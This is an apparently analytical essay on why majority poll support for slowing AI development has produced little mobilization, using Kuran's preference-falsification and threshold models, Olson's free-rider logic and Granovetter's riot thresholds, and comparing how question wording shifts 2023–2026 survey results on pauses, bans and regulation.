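# Whether public support for slowing AI is hidden, weakly held or low in priority

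## The puzzle and the three explanations

Majorities in the United States and several other countries tell pollsters that they want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), or companies to develop it more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet few people mention AI when asked what troubles them most. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list to choose from. In the autumn of 2026, about 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category that worries about AI would best fit.

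For years people behaved much as the Gallup answers would suggest. Few marched, gave money, joined a group or chose a candidate in order to slow AI down. Political scientists call such action mobilization, and its absence is puzzling if most adults want AI slowed down. People may hide this wish, hold it weakly or care more about other things. Only the first explanation fits the account of sudden revolutions that Timur Kuran, an economist at Duke University, published in 1989. He afterwards applied it to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe later that year, which surprised almost everyone. Kuran argued that a government can look secure because its opponents hide their views, and can fall quickly once they see how many they are. If people are hiding opposition to fast AI development in the same way, the lack of mobilization in the past few years is a poor guide to the next few.

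Mobilization is no longer weak against data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the side opposing their development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the November 2026 elections. It is harder to say whether those voters also wanted AI itself to slow down. Mills describes worries about electricity bills and water alongside a broader unease about the technology, and a person can vote against a nearby data center without any view on how quickly companies should train new models. "Slowing AI" can mean regulation, a slower pace of development, a temporary pause, a ban on more powerful systems, or limits on data centers, and someone can back one of these and reject the rest. So it remains an open question whether mobilization over the pace of AI is still weak.

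### Three respondents

Suppose a pollster telephones three people, and all three answer that AI is developing too fast.

Ellen works for a firm whose managers are relying heavily on AI tools this year. She would like AI development to slow, and tells a pollster so. At work she keeps this to herself, and when her manager asks about the new software, she praises it. Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* distinguishes between her private and public preferences. Her private preference is what she would express "in the absence of social pressures", as quoted from the book in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*. Her public preference is the one she conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Ellen can do this without lying, because silence that her colleagues read as agreement also conveys a preference.

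The behaviour is familiar outside AI. In *Preference Falsification* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a friend whose nomination to a government job went before the Senate. A senator she knew voted against her, and when she asked why, he wrote back that more people supported her than had voted for her. Econlib reports that researchers at Northwestern University confidentially interviewed 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan. Most said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. But a student who had only once nodded along in a seminar could truthfully say this, so the answers are weak evidence about how far pretence distorts opinion on any particular question.

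Ellen told the pollster the truth, which makes Kuran's account hard to apply to AI. Most adults will tell a stranger on the telephone that they want AI slowed, so the wish isn't secret in the way that opposition to a police state is. Falsification could still matter if people are open with interviewers but guarded with employers, colleagues or donors. It could also distort the polls through social desirability bias, the tendency to give an interviewer the answer that seems more acceptable. But that bias might run in either direction. Where caution sounds responsible, some respondents will say "too fast" without meaning it, and the polls will overstate how many people privately want AI slowed.

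Because Ellen stays silent, her colleagues cannot learn her view, and if several of them also keep quiet, each may conclude that the rest are enthusiasts. Beliefs about what other people think are called second-order beliefs, and a shared mistake in them is called pluralistic ignorance. People can misjudge one another just as badly without anyone lying, for example in an office where the subject never comes up.

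Tom also says "too fast", but when the pollster asks whether he would still want to slow down if China pressed ahead, he says no. President Trump has used the same argument against a slowdown, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Tom may have had no settled opinion and made up an answer on the spot, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Or he may have a settled opinion that depends on China, wanting both countries to slow down but preferring to race rather than fall behind. His reversal alone can't show which explanation is right, so the pollster could ask him both questions again three months later. His answers will vary if he had no opinion, but he will probably give the same pair if his preference is conditional, in which case he might be a dependable supporter of a treaty with China.

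Tom is a made-up example and may not be typical. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage its risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. A large majority chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Care is easy to favour, and a voter could choose it while expecting the work to continue at the same speed. Still, most respondents chose it even though the question mentioned competition with China.

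Denise has wanted AI slowed for three years, and the arguments about China and lost growth haven't changed her mind. But her rent has gone up twice since last summer, and rent is the issue that decides her vote.

### Direction, strength and salience

A pollster who asks whether AI is moving too fast records the direction of an opinion, meaning which side a person is on. Tom and Denise give the same answer, but they would be very different allies because their opinions differ in strength. Attitude strength is how long an opinion lasts, how well it resists counterargument and how much it guides behaviour. Salience is a separate property, meaning how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns when they think about politics or vote.

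People can feel strongly that AI should slow down and still vote on other issues. Suppose two candidates are running for Congress in Denise's district. One wants to slow AI and has no plan for housing. The other promises to hold down rents and would let AI companies go as fast as they like. If Denise gives rent a weight of 5 and AI a weight of 1, she votes for the housing candidate. If she then reads more about AI and becomes certain that it should slow down, she will still vote the same way, because the weights haven't changed. Her opinion on AI will decide her vote only if she comes to give AI more weight than rent, or if both candidates offer the same thing on rent.

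In *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*, Rowland (2026) asked Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, about the gap between voters' concern over inflation and their concern over the national debt. Bowman replied that price rises are immediate and everybody feels them, whereas debt is abstract and people do not think about it in their daily lives. She was not discussing AI, but for most people the pace of AI development is probably more like the debt than the price of groceries, since few will ever see a model in training. They would feel a layoff they blamed on AI, or a higher electricity bill, more directly.

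A ballot measure on a single subject, such as a data center, lets people vote on it without weighing it against other concerns, such as rent. This may explain how opponents won almost everywhere in November 2026 even though AI came last among the reasons for people's votes in a post-election poll that Mills describes. One general election is a poor test of how strongly people hold an opinion, because it makes them weigh many concerns at once. Denise would act on her opinion when rent is not at stake, by signing a petition or voting for a local moratorium, while Tom might do neither. Yet both could vote the same way in a contest between two candidates for Congress.

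### Seeing no way to act, and leaving it to others

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, fits none of the three descriptions well. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He gave his name to a reporter, so he was hardly hiding his view, and a threat to his living bears directly on his daily life. But he saw no way to act on his concern, saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

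Political scientists use the term efficacy for the missing belief, that a person's own action, or their group's, can change the outcome. Theusch may not be unusual in lacking it. Majorities across age groups and education levels doubt that government policy will ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Doubting the government differs slightly from doubting oneself, but someone who expects nothing from Washington has little reason to write to it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard something similar from voters. Mills quotes him as saying they were angry less about any specific thing AI had done than about a world "less and less in their control".

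Low efficacy can keep people at home even when they speak freely, hold firm views and rank AI near the top of their concerns. So can a calculation that the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some benefits go to everyone if they go to anyone. A slower pace of AI development is one of these, because a campaign that won it could not reserve it for its own members. Let *B* be what the slower pace is worth to one person, *c* what it costs her to join the campaign, and Δ*p* the amount by which her joining raises the campaign's chance of success. If she counts only her own gain, she joins when

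Δ*p* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose a slower pace is worth $10,000 to a supporter, and her joining a campaign raises its chance of success by one in a million. Her expected gain from joining is one cent, and she values an evening spent at a meeting at more than that. If the campaign succeeds without her, she still receives the full $10,000. Every other supporter has the same reason to leave the work to others, which is called free-riding. Olson concluded that a large group may therefore fail to pursue an interest that all its members share, even when they all know that they share it.

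He allowed for exceptions. A group can compel people to contribute, as a union does when everyone in a workplace must pay dues. It can offer selective incentives, which are benefits that only participants receive, such as insurance or company. Small groups with large stakes also have an easier time, because a single member may gain enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone. This advantage of small groups favours the AI industry over its critics. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025, according to Mills. The same advantage may favour neighbours of a proposed data center over people who worry about AI in general, since the neighbours are few and the burdens fall on them.

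Olson's argument applies to nearly every large cause. People have the same incentive to free-ride on climate change and abortion, yet both have drawn large protests. People also take part out of duty, anger or the pleasure of being with others, which the inequality above leaves out. Free-riding can therefore explain why fewer people take part in a large cause than support it. Explaining why AI has drawn fewer people than other causes with similar support requires another factor, such as a lack of organizations to join.

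### Why the answer matters for forecasting

All five explanations are compatible with a lack of public protest, and more than one may apply to the same person. They differ in what would lead people to protest.

If many people are like Ellen, a small event might be enough to make them act openly. Each has a threshold, the share of others who must already be acting openly before she joins them. Each new participant can bring that share up to the next person's threshold, and this process is called a cascade. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argued that a government that appears unshakeable can lose its support after a slight surge in the opposition's apparent size, and that events insignificant in themselves can cause the surge. For AI, such an event might be a few respected people speaking out and keeping their jobs. Sunstein adds that it can be hard or even impossible to know beforehand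 what circumstances would lead people to reveal their views. The most useful warning sign would be a gap between what people say openly and what they say when their individual answers are concealed. Researchers can look for this gap with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without any respondent revealing their own. Kuran also observed that a revolution looks inevitable in hindsight. Similarly, almost any sudden change can be explained afterwards as the release of concealed opinions, but only evidence gathered before the change can show that people held them.

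If most people are like the unsettled version of Tom, the public has no hidden opposition to AI that could come into the open. A serious accident could turn people against AI, but a persuasive speech about China could change their minds again. A forecaster would check whether people's answers change with the wording of the question or when they are asked it again. Party leaders would have a lot of influence, since many voters without a firm view would adopt theirs.

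Denise will start voting on AI when it affects her pay or her bills, when housing costs ease, or when rival candidates agree about everything else. If many people change in this way, ordinary surveys should show more of them naming AI as a leading problem before many march or vote over it. Surveys might not give this warning before a cascade.

People who see no way to act will probably start when they see others succeed. If one town stops a data center, for example, people in the next town learn that it can be done. Signs of this effect would be new organizations and a growing belief that pressure works. The same news could discourage a free-rider by giving her more reason to think that others will manage without her. She would join a group that asks little of her or offers something she can get only by taking part.

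## Kuran's threshold model and what each explanation predicts

Ellen could hurt her standing at work by criticizing the new software to her manager, but praising it would mean saying something she doesn't believe. Kuran built his account of revolutions on this trade-off. He set out the account in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used it in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part, and developed it at length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

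In the 1989 version a government and an opposition compete for support, and everyone else must side openly with one of them. Let *S* be the share who side with the opposition. Kuran assumes that a larger side has more to offer its members, such as company and a sense of importance. So the reward for open opposition, *F*(*S*), rises as the opposition grows, while the reward for open loyalty, *f*(1 − *S*), falls. Each person also has a private preference *x*, which runs from 0 for someone wholly behind the government to 1 for someone wholly behind the opposition. Kuran defines it as the position she would take in a secret ballot. She is more comfortable the closer her public position is to this private one, and *N* measures her comfort. She sides with the opposition when

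*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Her threshold is the value of *S* at which the two choices are worth the same to her.

Invented numbers can illustrate Ellen's choice between praising fast AI development and criticizing it. Suppose each choice brings her a reward equal to the share of colleagues who have made it, plus comfort equal to its closeness to her private view, which is 0.8 on the scale. If nobody else is openly critical, praise is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to her and criticism is worth 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, so she praises. Once 20% of her colleagues are openly critical, both choices are worth 1, so her threshold is 20%. If the firm began passing over critics for promotion, and this reduced the value of criticizing by 0.2, her threshold would rise to 30%.

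The inequality has no term for what Ellen would gain if AI did slow down. Kuran left it out because one person among millions hardly affects the result, which is also why Olson expected people to free-ride. People in Kuran's model join the opposition because they dislike lying and it has become safe enough to stop, not because they hope to bring down the government. The model therefore doesn't help explain someone like Theusch, the truck driver who sees no way to affect what happens to his job, because everyone in it is as powerless as he feels and some of them still revolt.

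In his 1995 book, Kuran added a slower effect. Concealment also distorts what a society knows, because arguments that nobody makes in public reach few people. Someone who has never heard the case against a policy may come to support it sincerely, so an opposition that hides for long enough can shrink.

### Ten people

Kuran's best-known example is a society of ten people whose thresholds, in percent, are:

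0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, which puts the opposition at 10%. The next two people would join only if it reached 20%, so they stay loyal, and so does everyone after them.

If the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10 and the other nine stay the same, the first person's protest is enough to bring her in, and the opposition reaches 20%. The third person then joins and makes it 30%, which is enough for the fourth. This continues until the ninth person, whose threshold is 80, brings it to 90%. The tenth stays out because he would join only if everyone already had.

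An observer could not have predicted this, because each version of the society has one open opponent and nine people who appear loyal before the second person acts. Knowing roughly how discontented people were would not have helped much either, since the average threshold falls only from 47 to 46. If everyone except the first person had a threshold of 20, the average would be just 18, and most of the society would be far readier to revolt than in Kuran's example. Yet the opposition would still stop at 10%, because nobody else would join until it reached 20%. The outcome depends on the gaps between one threshold and the next. If the third person had needed 30% rather than 20%, the opposition would have stopped at 20% after the second person joined.

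Predicting a revolution from people's thresholds would require knowing each one almost exactly, and people may not know their own until they face the choice. Researchers can instead simulate many societies and look for general patterns. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer experiments designed to find the conditions in which Kuran's cascades are possible but rare. Simulating his theory required stating it more precisely than he had.

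In 1989 Kuran proposed a cruder measure, revolutionary potential, which is the size of the possible shift in open opposition minus the size of the push needed to start it. He compared two societies in which nobody openly opposes the government. In the first, people would have to expect the opposition to reach 50% before their expectations became self-fulfilling, and it would then settle at 80%, so the revolutionary potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the second, they would need to expect only 20%, and the whole population would end up in opposition, so the revolutionary potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

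### What can start a cascade

People may come to expect a larger opposition, for instance because someone exposes how many others are pretending. The rewards and penalties may change, so that people lose less by dissenting. Or people may become more discontented in private. Kuran argued in 1989 that growing private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one. In one of his diagrams, a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition in private, but nobody joins it openly because no one will go first. A revolution can start more easily in the ten-person society because someone there will go first. An insult from an official could then lower the second person's threshold enough to set off the revolution.

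Iran was Kuran's main case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran attributed the revolution largely to reduced repression. The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed civilians tried by military tribunals to have open trials, which made it safer to criticize him and easier to see how many others did.

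The evidence that Iranians had been hiding their views is weaker than the evidence that the revolution was a surprise. When the Shah founded a new party about four years before his fall, most politically significant Iranians hurried to join it, and many said afterwards that they had resented doing so. But Kuran acknowledged that anyone who served a fallen government has good reason to say they did it unwillingly. He also noted that after ordinary elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did.

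Kuran considered why people in such a society don't poll one another to find out what everyone thinks. Polls take time and money, he observed, and most of the benefit would go to other people. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because pollsters have repeatedly asked about the pace of AI and newspapers have printed the results. If most supporters of a slowdown kept quiet only because they thought they were alone, the published majorities should already have led some of them to speak up.

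That argument has gaps, because people may not have seen the polls or may not believe them. Ellen also needs to know whether her colleagues will back her in front of her manager, and a national poll only measures what strangers will say to an interviewer. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, criticizes writers on the Arab Spring for losing important parts of the early threshold models. But he mentions one refinement that would suit Ellen's case, in which a person's threshold depends more on people she knows than on strangers. A cascade could then spread through one company or profession even if the rest of the country had no hidden views to reveal. Such a cascade might matter a good deal, because Kuran's model gives people different weights. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Similarly, an engineer who trains AI models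 may count for more than most people who answer polls.

### A surge with nothing hidden

Suppose now that ten people conceal nothing, and that eight of them tell anyone who asks that AI should slow down. Each acts on this, by going to a protest for example, only if

salience × strength × efficacy > cost.

This rule and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Kuran. If salience is 0.1, strength is 10, efficacy is 1 and the cost of acting is 2, the left side is 1, which is less than 2, so none of the eight acts. Telling them that eight in ten people agree with them changes none of the four numbers, so still none acts. If salience then rises to 0.3, perhaps because layoffs have begun nearby, the left side becomes 3 and all eight act.

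The people at the protest had been saying what they thought all along. But because nobody had been there the week before, a reporter who saw the crowd could easily conclude that they had only now dared to say it.

The jump is sharp only because the eight are identical. If their salience instead ranged evenly from 0.04 to 0.18, a general rise of 0.05 would lead two of them to protest, and all eight would protest only after a rise of more than 0.16. Real people differ, so a gradual rise in salience should usually produce a gradual rise in protest. A big event can still lead many people to act in the same week.

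Multiplying the terms is also a choice, and it means that a person won't act if any term is zero. Someone who is certain that AI should slow down and thinks about little else will do nothing if her efficacy is zero. The example also holds efficacy fixed. If hearing about the eight in ten made people think that they could win, efficacy would rise and some might act. News of a majority can therefore lead people to act even if they never hid their views, so a response to such news doesn't prove that they were hiding them.

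Sudden mobilization therefore does not show that people had falsified their preferences. Kuran made a related point about economists who infer people's wishes from their behaviour. In *Private and Public Preferences*, he argued that someone who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but not necessarily that he wants a change of government. He may have gone along with his friends. Similarly, someone who stays at home shows only that she preferred to stay at home, which is compatible with every explanation in this debate.

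### Thresholds without fear

Before Kuran, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) applied the idea of a threshold to people deciding whether to join a riot. In his model, radicals have low thresholds because they gain a lot from rioting and don't much mind being arrested. Respectable citizens have high ones. Instigators, who will riot alone, have a threshold of 0%, and people who would never join have a threshold of 100%.

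He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first person and the riot ends with one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe a mob in the first case and a lone vandal in the second.

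The arithmetic is the same as in Kuran's example. Let *G*(*r*) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. If a share *r* is acting today, *G*(*r*) will act tomorrow, and the crowd stops growing when *G*(*r*) = *r*. In the original ten-person society, *G*(10%) = 10%, so the opposition stays where it is. Once the second person's threshold falls, *G*(10%) = 20% and *G*(20%) = 30%, so the opposition keeps growing. But *G* contains no information about why people have those thresholds. Two societies with the same thresholds will follow the same path, even if people in one are afraid to speak and people in the other just don't think a small protest is worth the discomfort.

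The people in Granovetter's crowd need not have hidden their views. Joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows, since the police can't arrest everyone. It may also become more useful, because a large protest gets news coverage that a small one doesn't. A nurse who tells all her friends that she wants AI companies to pause might skip a protest of a dozen people outside one company's office, but go to the next one because she hears that thousands are expected.

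The salience illustration can become a cascade of this kind. Suppose salience times strength times efficacy comes to 2.1 for the first of the eight supporters and 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 for the others. Acting alone requires a figure above 2, and each person already acting lowers that requirement by 0.2. The first person acts because 2.1 is more than 2. The requirement falls to 1.8, so the second joins, then to 1.6, so the third joins, and eventually all eight are acting. If the first person's figure were 1.9, nobody would act. A pollster would have found the same eight supporters either way, with little chance of detecting the 0.2 difference. So a surprise surge in action isn't evidence of concealment either, because polls can accurately measure what people want without showing when they will act on it.

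### Same-sex marriage: revealed or changed?

Americans came to accept same-sex marriage faster than many people expected, and some writers treat this as a case of hidden preferences coming out. Readers of the economist David Friedman's blog argued over this. One objected that it would count as preference falsification only if people had privately favoured same-sex marriage while claiming to oppose it. Another answered that most people had never thought seriously about it and so repeated what they took to be the respectable view. Someone then asked what private view these people could have falsified.

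Secret ballots let people express what Kuran calls their private preferences, so votes on same-sex marriage can help show whether Americans were hiding their support for it. In November 2008, about 52% of California voters approved Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in the state, and between 1998 and 2012 voters in about thirty states approved constitutional bans. If a majority of voters had privately supported same-sex marriage, they could have defeated these measures without revealing how they voted. Support in polls also took about twenty-five years to rise from about a quarter of adults in the mid-1990s to roughly 70% in the early 2020s. Some people surely hid their support, but most of the change seems to have been in what people privately thought, partly because younger generations replaced older ones.

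Concealment did matter in another way. As one of the blog's readers pointed out, when most gay people kept their sexuality secret, others had fewer chances to see that they were ordinary. Friends and relatives who came out gave people a reason to change their minds, but didn't reveal a hidden majority. Something similar could happen with AI if engineers began to describe risks they had known about for years but kept to themselves, because this would be new information to the public.

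Another reader compared preference falsification to an office where everyone orders tofu because they believe their colleagues are strict vegetarians. When someone spots a meat snack in the boss's bag, they all admit they would rather have hamburgers. He argued that if they had been indifferent between hamburgers and tofu, there would be no cascade, because nobody would gain by switching. This is true if the only reason to switch is to stop pretending, but people who want to fit in can also switch in a cascade, even if they don't care which option the group settles on. The sociologist Damon Centola ran experiments in which a committed minority tried to overturn a group's social convention. According to Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, four dissenters in a group of 20 had no effect, while five converted everyone. The 25% figure probably does not carry over to politics, where people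 have money and beliefs at stake, but the experiments show that a group can reverse itself abruptly even when nobody is hiding a preference for the new position.

People like the unsettled version of Tom could do the same. If "AI is moving too fast" is now the respectable thing to say, a change in what sounds respectable could lead many of them to say the opposite with about as much conviction.

### Telling the explanations apart

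The table below treats each explanation as if it applied to everyone who says that AI should slow down. In real populations, different explanations apply to different people, so researchers are more likely to find weak versions of several patterns than a pure version of one.

The most direct test for hidden support is to compare anonymous answers with attributable ones. List experiments can make this comparison. If support is only weakly held or low in priority, people have no reason to answer differently when they are anonymous. If fewer people support slowing AI when their answers are anonymous, some are hiding their opposition to slowing it.

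Mistaken beliefs about other people's views are weaker evidence of hidden support, because they can arise without anyone hiding a view. Pollsters can't use an issue's rank among voters' concerns to tell weak opinions from strong but low-priority ones, because both put AI near the bottom of the list. They can tell them apart by changing the question's wording, since Denise, whose opinion is strong, will give the same answer to each version, and Tom, whose opinion is weak, may not.

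A shocking event would produce some reaction under every explanation, so researchers would need to know what the people who reacted had said in earlier interviews. If the new protesters had already told an interviewer that AI should slow down but had ranked the issue as a low priority, the event raised its salience. If they had said that the pace was fine, the event may have changed their minds, or they may have been concealing their views. Researchers could distinguish between those two possibilities only if they had also measured the protesters' views anonymously before the event.

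Most people already tell pollsters that AI should slow down, so Ellen's version of the hidden-support explanation is the one worth testing. For that version, the useful comparison in the first row of the table is between what people tell a pollster and what they would say with their manager listening.

| | Hidden support | Weak support | Low-salience support | Low-efficacy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
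| **Anonymous against attributable answers** | More people want AI slowed when nobody can trace their answer | No consistent gap, unless one answer sounds more respectable | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| **Beliefs about others** | People underestimate how many agree with them | Vague guesses that may err either way | Possibly too low, because the subject seldom comes up | Often accurate, but people doubt that a majority will get its way |
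| **Sensitivity to wording** | Low when answers are anonymous | High, with reversals after a counterargument | Low | Low for the policy itself, higher for questions about whether it can work |
| **Rank among issues** | May be high in anonymous answers | Low | Low | May be high |
| **Effect of learning the true majority** | Many more people speak and act openly | Some adopt the majority's view, but few take costly action | Almost none | Small, unless people conclude that they can win |
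| **Effect of a shocking event** | Even a minor event may bring out people who already held the view | Opinion swings and may swing back | AI rises among people's concerns and action follows, perhaps briefly | Worry grows, but action follows only if people see something that works |
| **Whether polls gave advance warning** | Ordinary polls miss the support, though anonymous methods may find it | Polls overstate how many people will act | Polls show the support early, and AI's rank rises before people act | Polls show the support early, and belief in success rises before people act |

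## What polls say about the pace of AI, and how wording changes the answer

Tom dropped his support for slowing AI when the pollster mentioned China. If many respondents are like him, majorities for a slowdown should shrink or vanish when pollsters change the question. Some do shrink, especially those for a pause or a ban. But a majority of the public never chose speed over caution in the questions described below.

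### How many people say "too fast"

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. The Los Angeles Times reported that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

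Seven months earlier, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center had asked a similar question and let people say they were not sure. Its report, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, found that 63% of adults chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Other polls in 2026 gave both higher and lower figures. In a May YouGov poll for The Economist, 71% said the pace was too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lowest figure is from Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), which reported in mid-September that half of voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast.

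September was unusual because the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Yet the AP-NORC result is only a point above Pew's from February, so the news may have changed few people's minds. As early as 2023, 72% of American voters told YouGov they wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, commissioned that poll.

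CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that survey respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September 2026.

Majorities for regulation are about as large. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Quinnipiac University (2026) offered only two answers, and 74% of adults said in March that the government was not doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 77% of 1,002 registered voters surveyed for Fox News in May called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

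These answers are weaker evidence of what people think about the pace of AI. A parent who wants a law against fake nude images of schoolchildren might answer "too little" but be happy for companies to train new models as fast as they like. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43% thought the government had done too little, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

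### Outside the United States

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news outlet POLITICO. It offered them two positions: that AI is already good enough, so further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because the benefits would be significant. A Ukrainian report on the poll, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, puts support for the pause at 45.1% to 50.8% and support for continuing at 30.6% to 39.8%. According to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in the United Kingdom, with France, Spain, Canada and the United States in between. Support fell short of half in Germany and exceeded half in the United Kingdom by less than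 the margin of error, although Digi24 calls the result a majority for a pause.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), covered more of the world but did not include a question about pace. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was well above the midpoint in every country, highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in India and South Africa.

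They then ran a conjoint experiment, which tests how each feature of a proposal affects people's choices. Each respondent chose between two made-up plans for regulating AI. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. Respondents chose safety-first plans about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first plans, roughly 56% to 44%. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large.

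The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and more modest in India. In China the estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). A gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if Chinese respondents had no preference. The Chinese result matters because Americans who oppose a slowdown usually give Chinese competition as their reason. The survey gives little sign that people in China oppose safety rules, but it doesn't show whether they would accept slower progress to get them.

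Several other international surveys also left out this question. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries, including Japan and South Korea, mainly about their awareness of AI, their concern or excitement about it, and their trust in governments to regulate it. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that in spring 2024, majorities in eleven countries favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. Respondents' demand for strict workplace rules was highest when layoffs brought a firm no extra profit, and fell sharply when the firm also created new jobs.

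Opinion in continental Europe looks less settled. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about the merits of AI, according to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*. None of these surveys asked people in Asia whether AI should develop more slowly, so almost all the international evidence that people want slower development comes from North America and Western Europe.

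### Rules, a pause or a ban

Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to the effective altruism movement, ran an early poll on a pause in April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for one. The researchers surveyed 2,444 American adults from an online panel and adjusted the results to match the population. They mentioned in their question that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and they let people choose a neutral answer. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

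YouGov had recently tried three other wordings and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities suggested that its own result might differ because its question was more neutral. The counterargument in that question can't be the whole reason, because one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still drew 60% support.

Pollsters have since measured support for a pause with quite different questions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults, which the survey company funded itself. Two-thirds favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. Respondents were first told that "some experts" had proposed the pause "until stronger regulations are in place". The question included no opposing view, and the condition makes the pause sound short and purposeful.

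The most useful comparison is in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute tested the same policy against different alternatives. The options were a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, mandatory safety and security standards, and no regulation (with users responsible for anything illegal). When the choice was between standards and no regulation, voters chose standards by 78% to 8%. The table shows the results for the ban, alongside the other results on a pause.

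| Date and place | Choice | For a pause or ban | For the alternative | Neutral or unsure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, US | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% | 25% | 24% | Rethink Priorities |
| July–August 2025, US | Support or oppose a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% | 17% | Verasight |
| June 2026, US | A ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% | AI Policy Institute |
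| June 2026, US | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |

The two results from June 2026 differ by 42 points, even though they come from the same people in the same interview. The rows therefore don't show that support for a pause rose after 2023 and fell sharply in 2026.

That difference doesn't show that voters were confused, either. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. Since 66% preferred standards to the ban and 63% preferred the ban to no regulation, at least 29% must have given both answers, treating the ban as a fallback. Reporters could honestly write that most voters want to halt more powerful AI or that few do, depending on whether they saw only the 63% or only the 21%.

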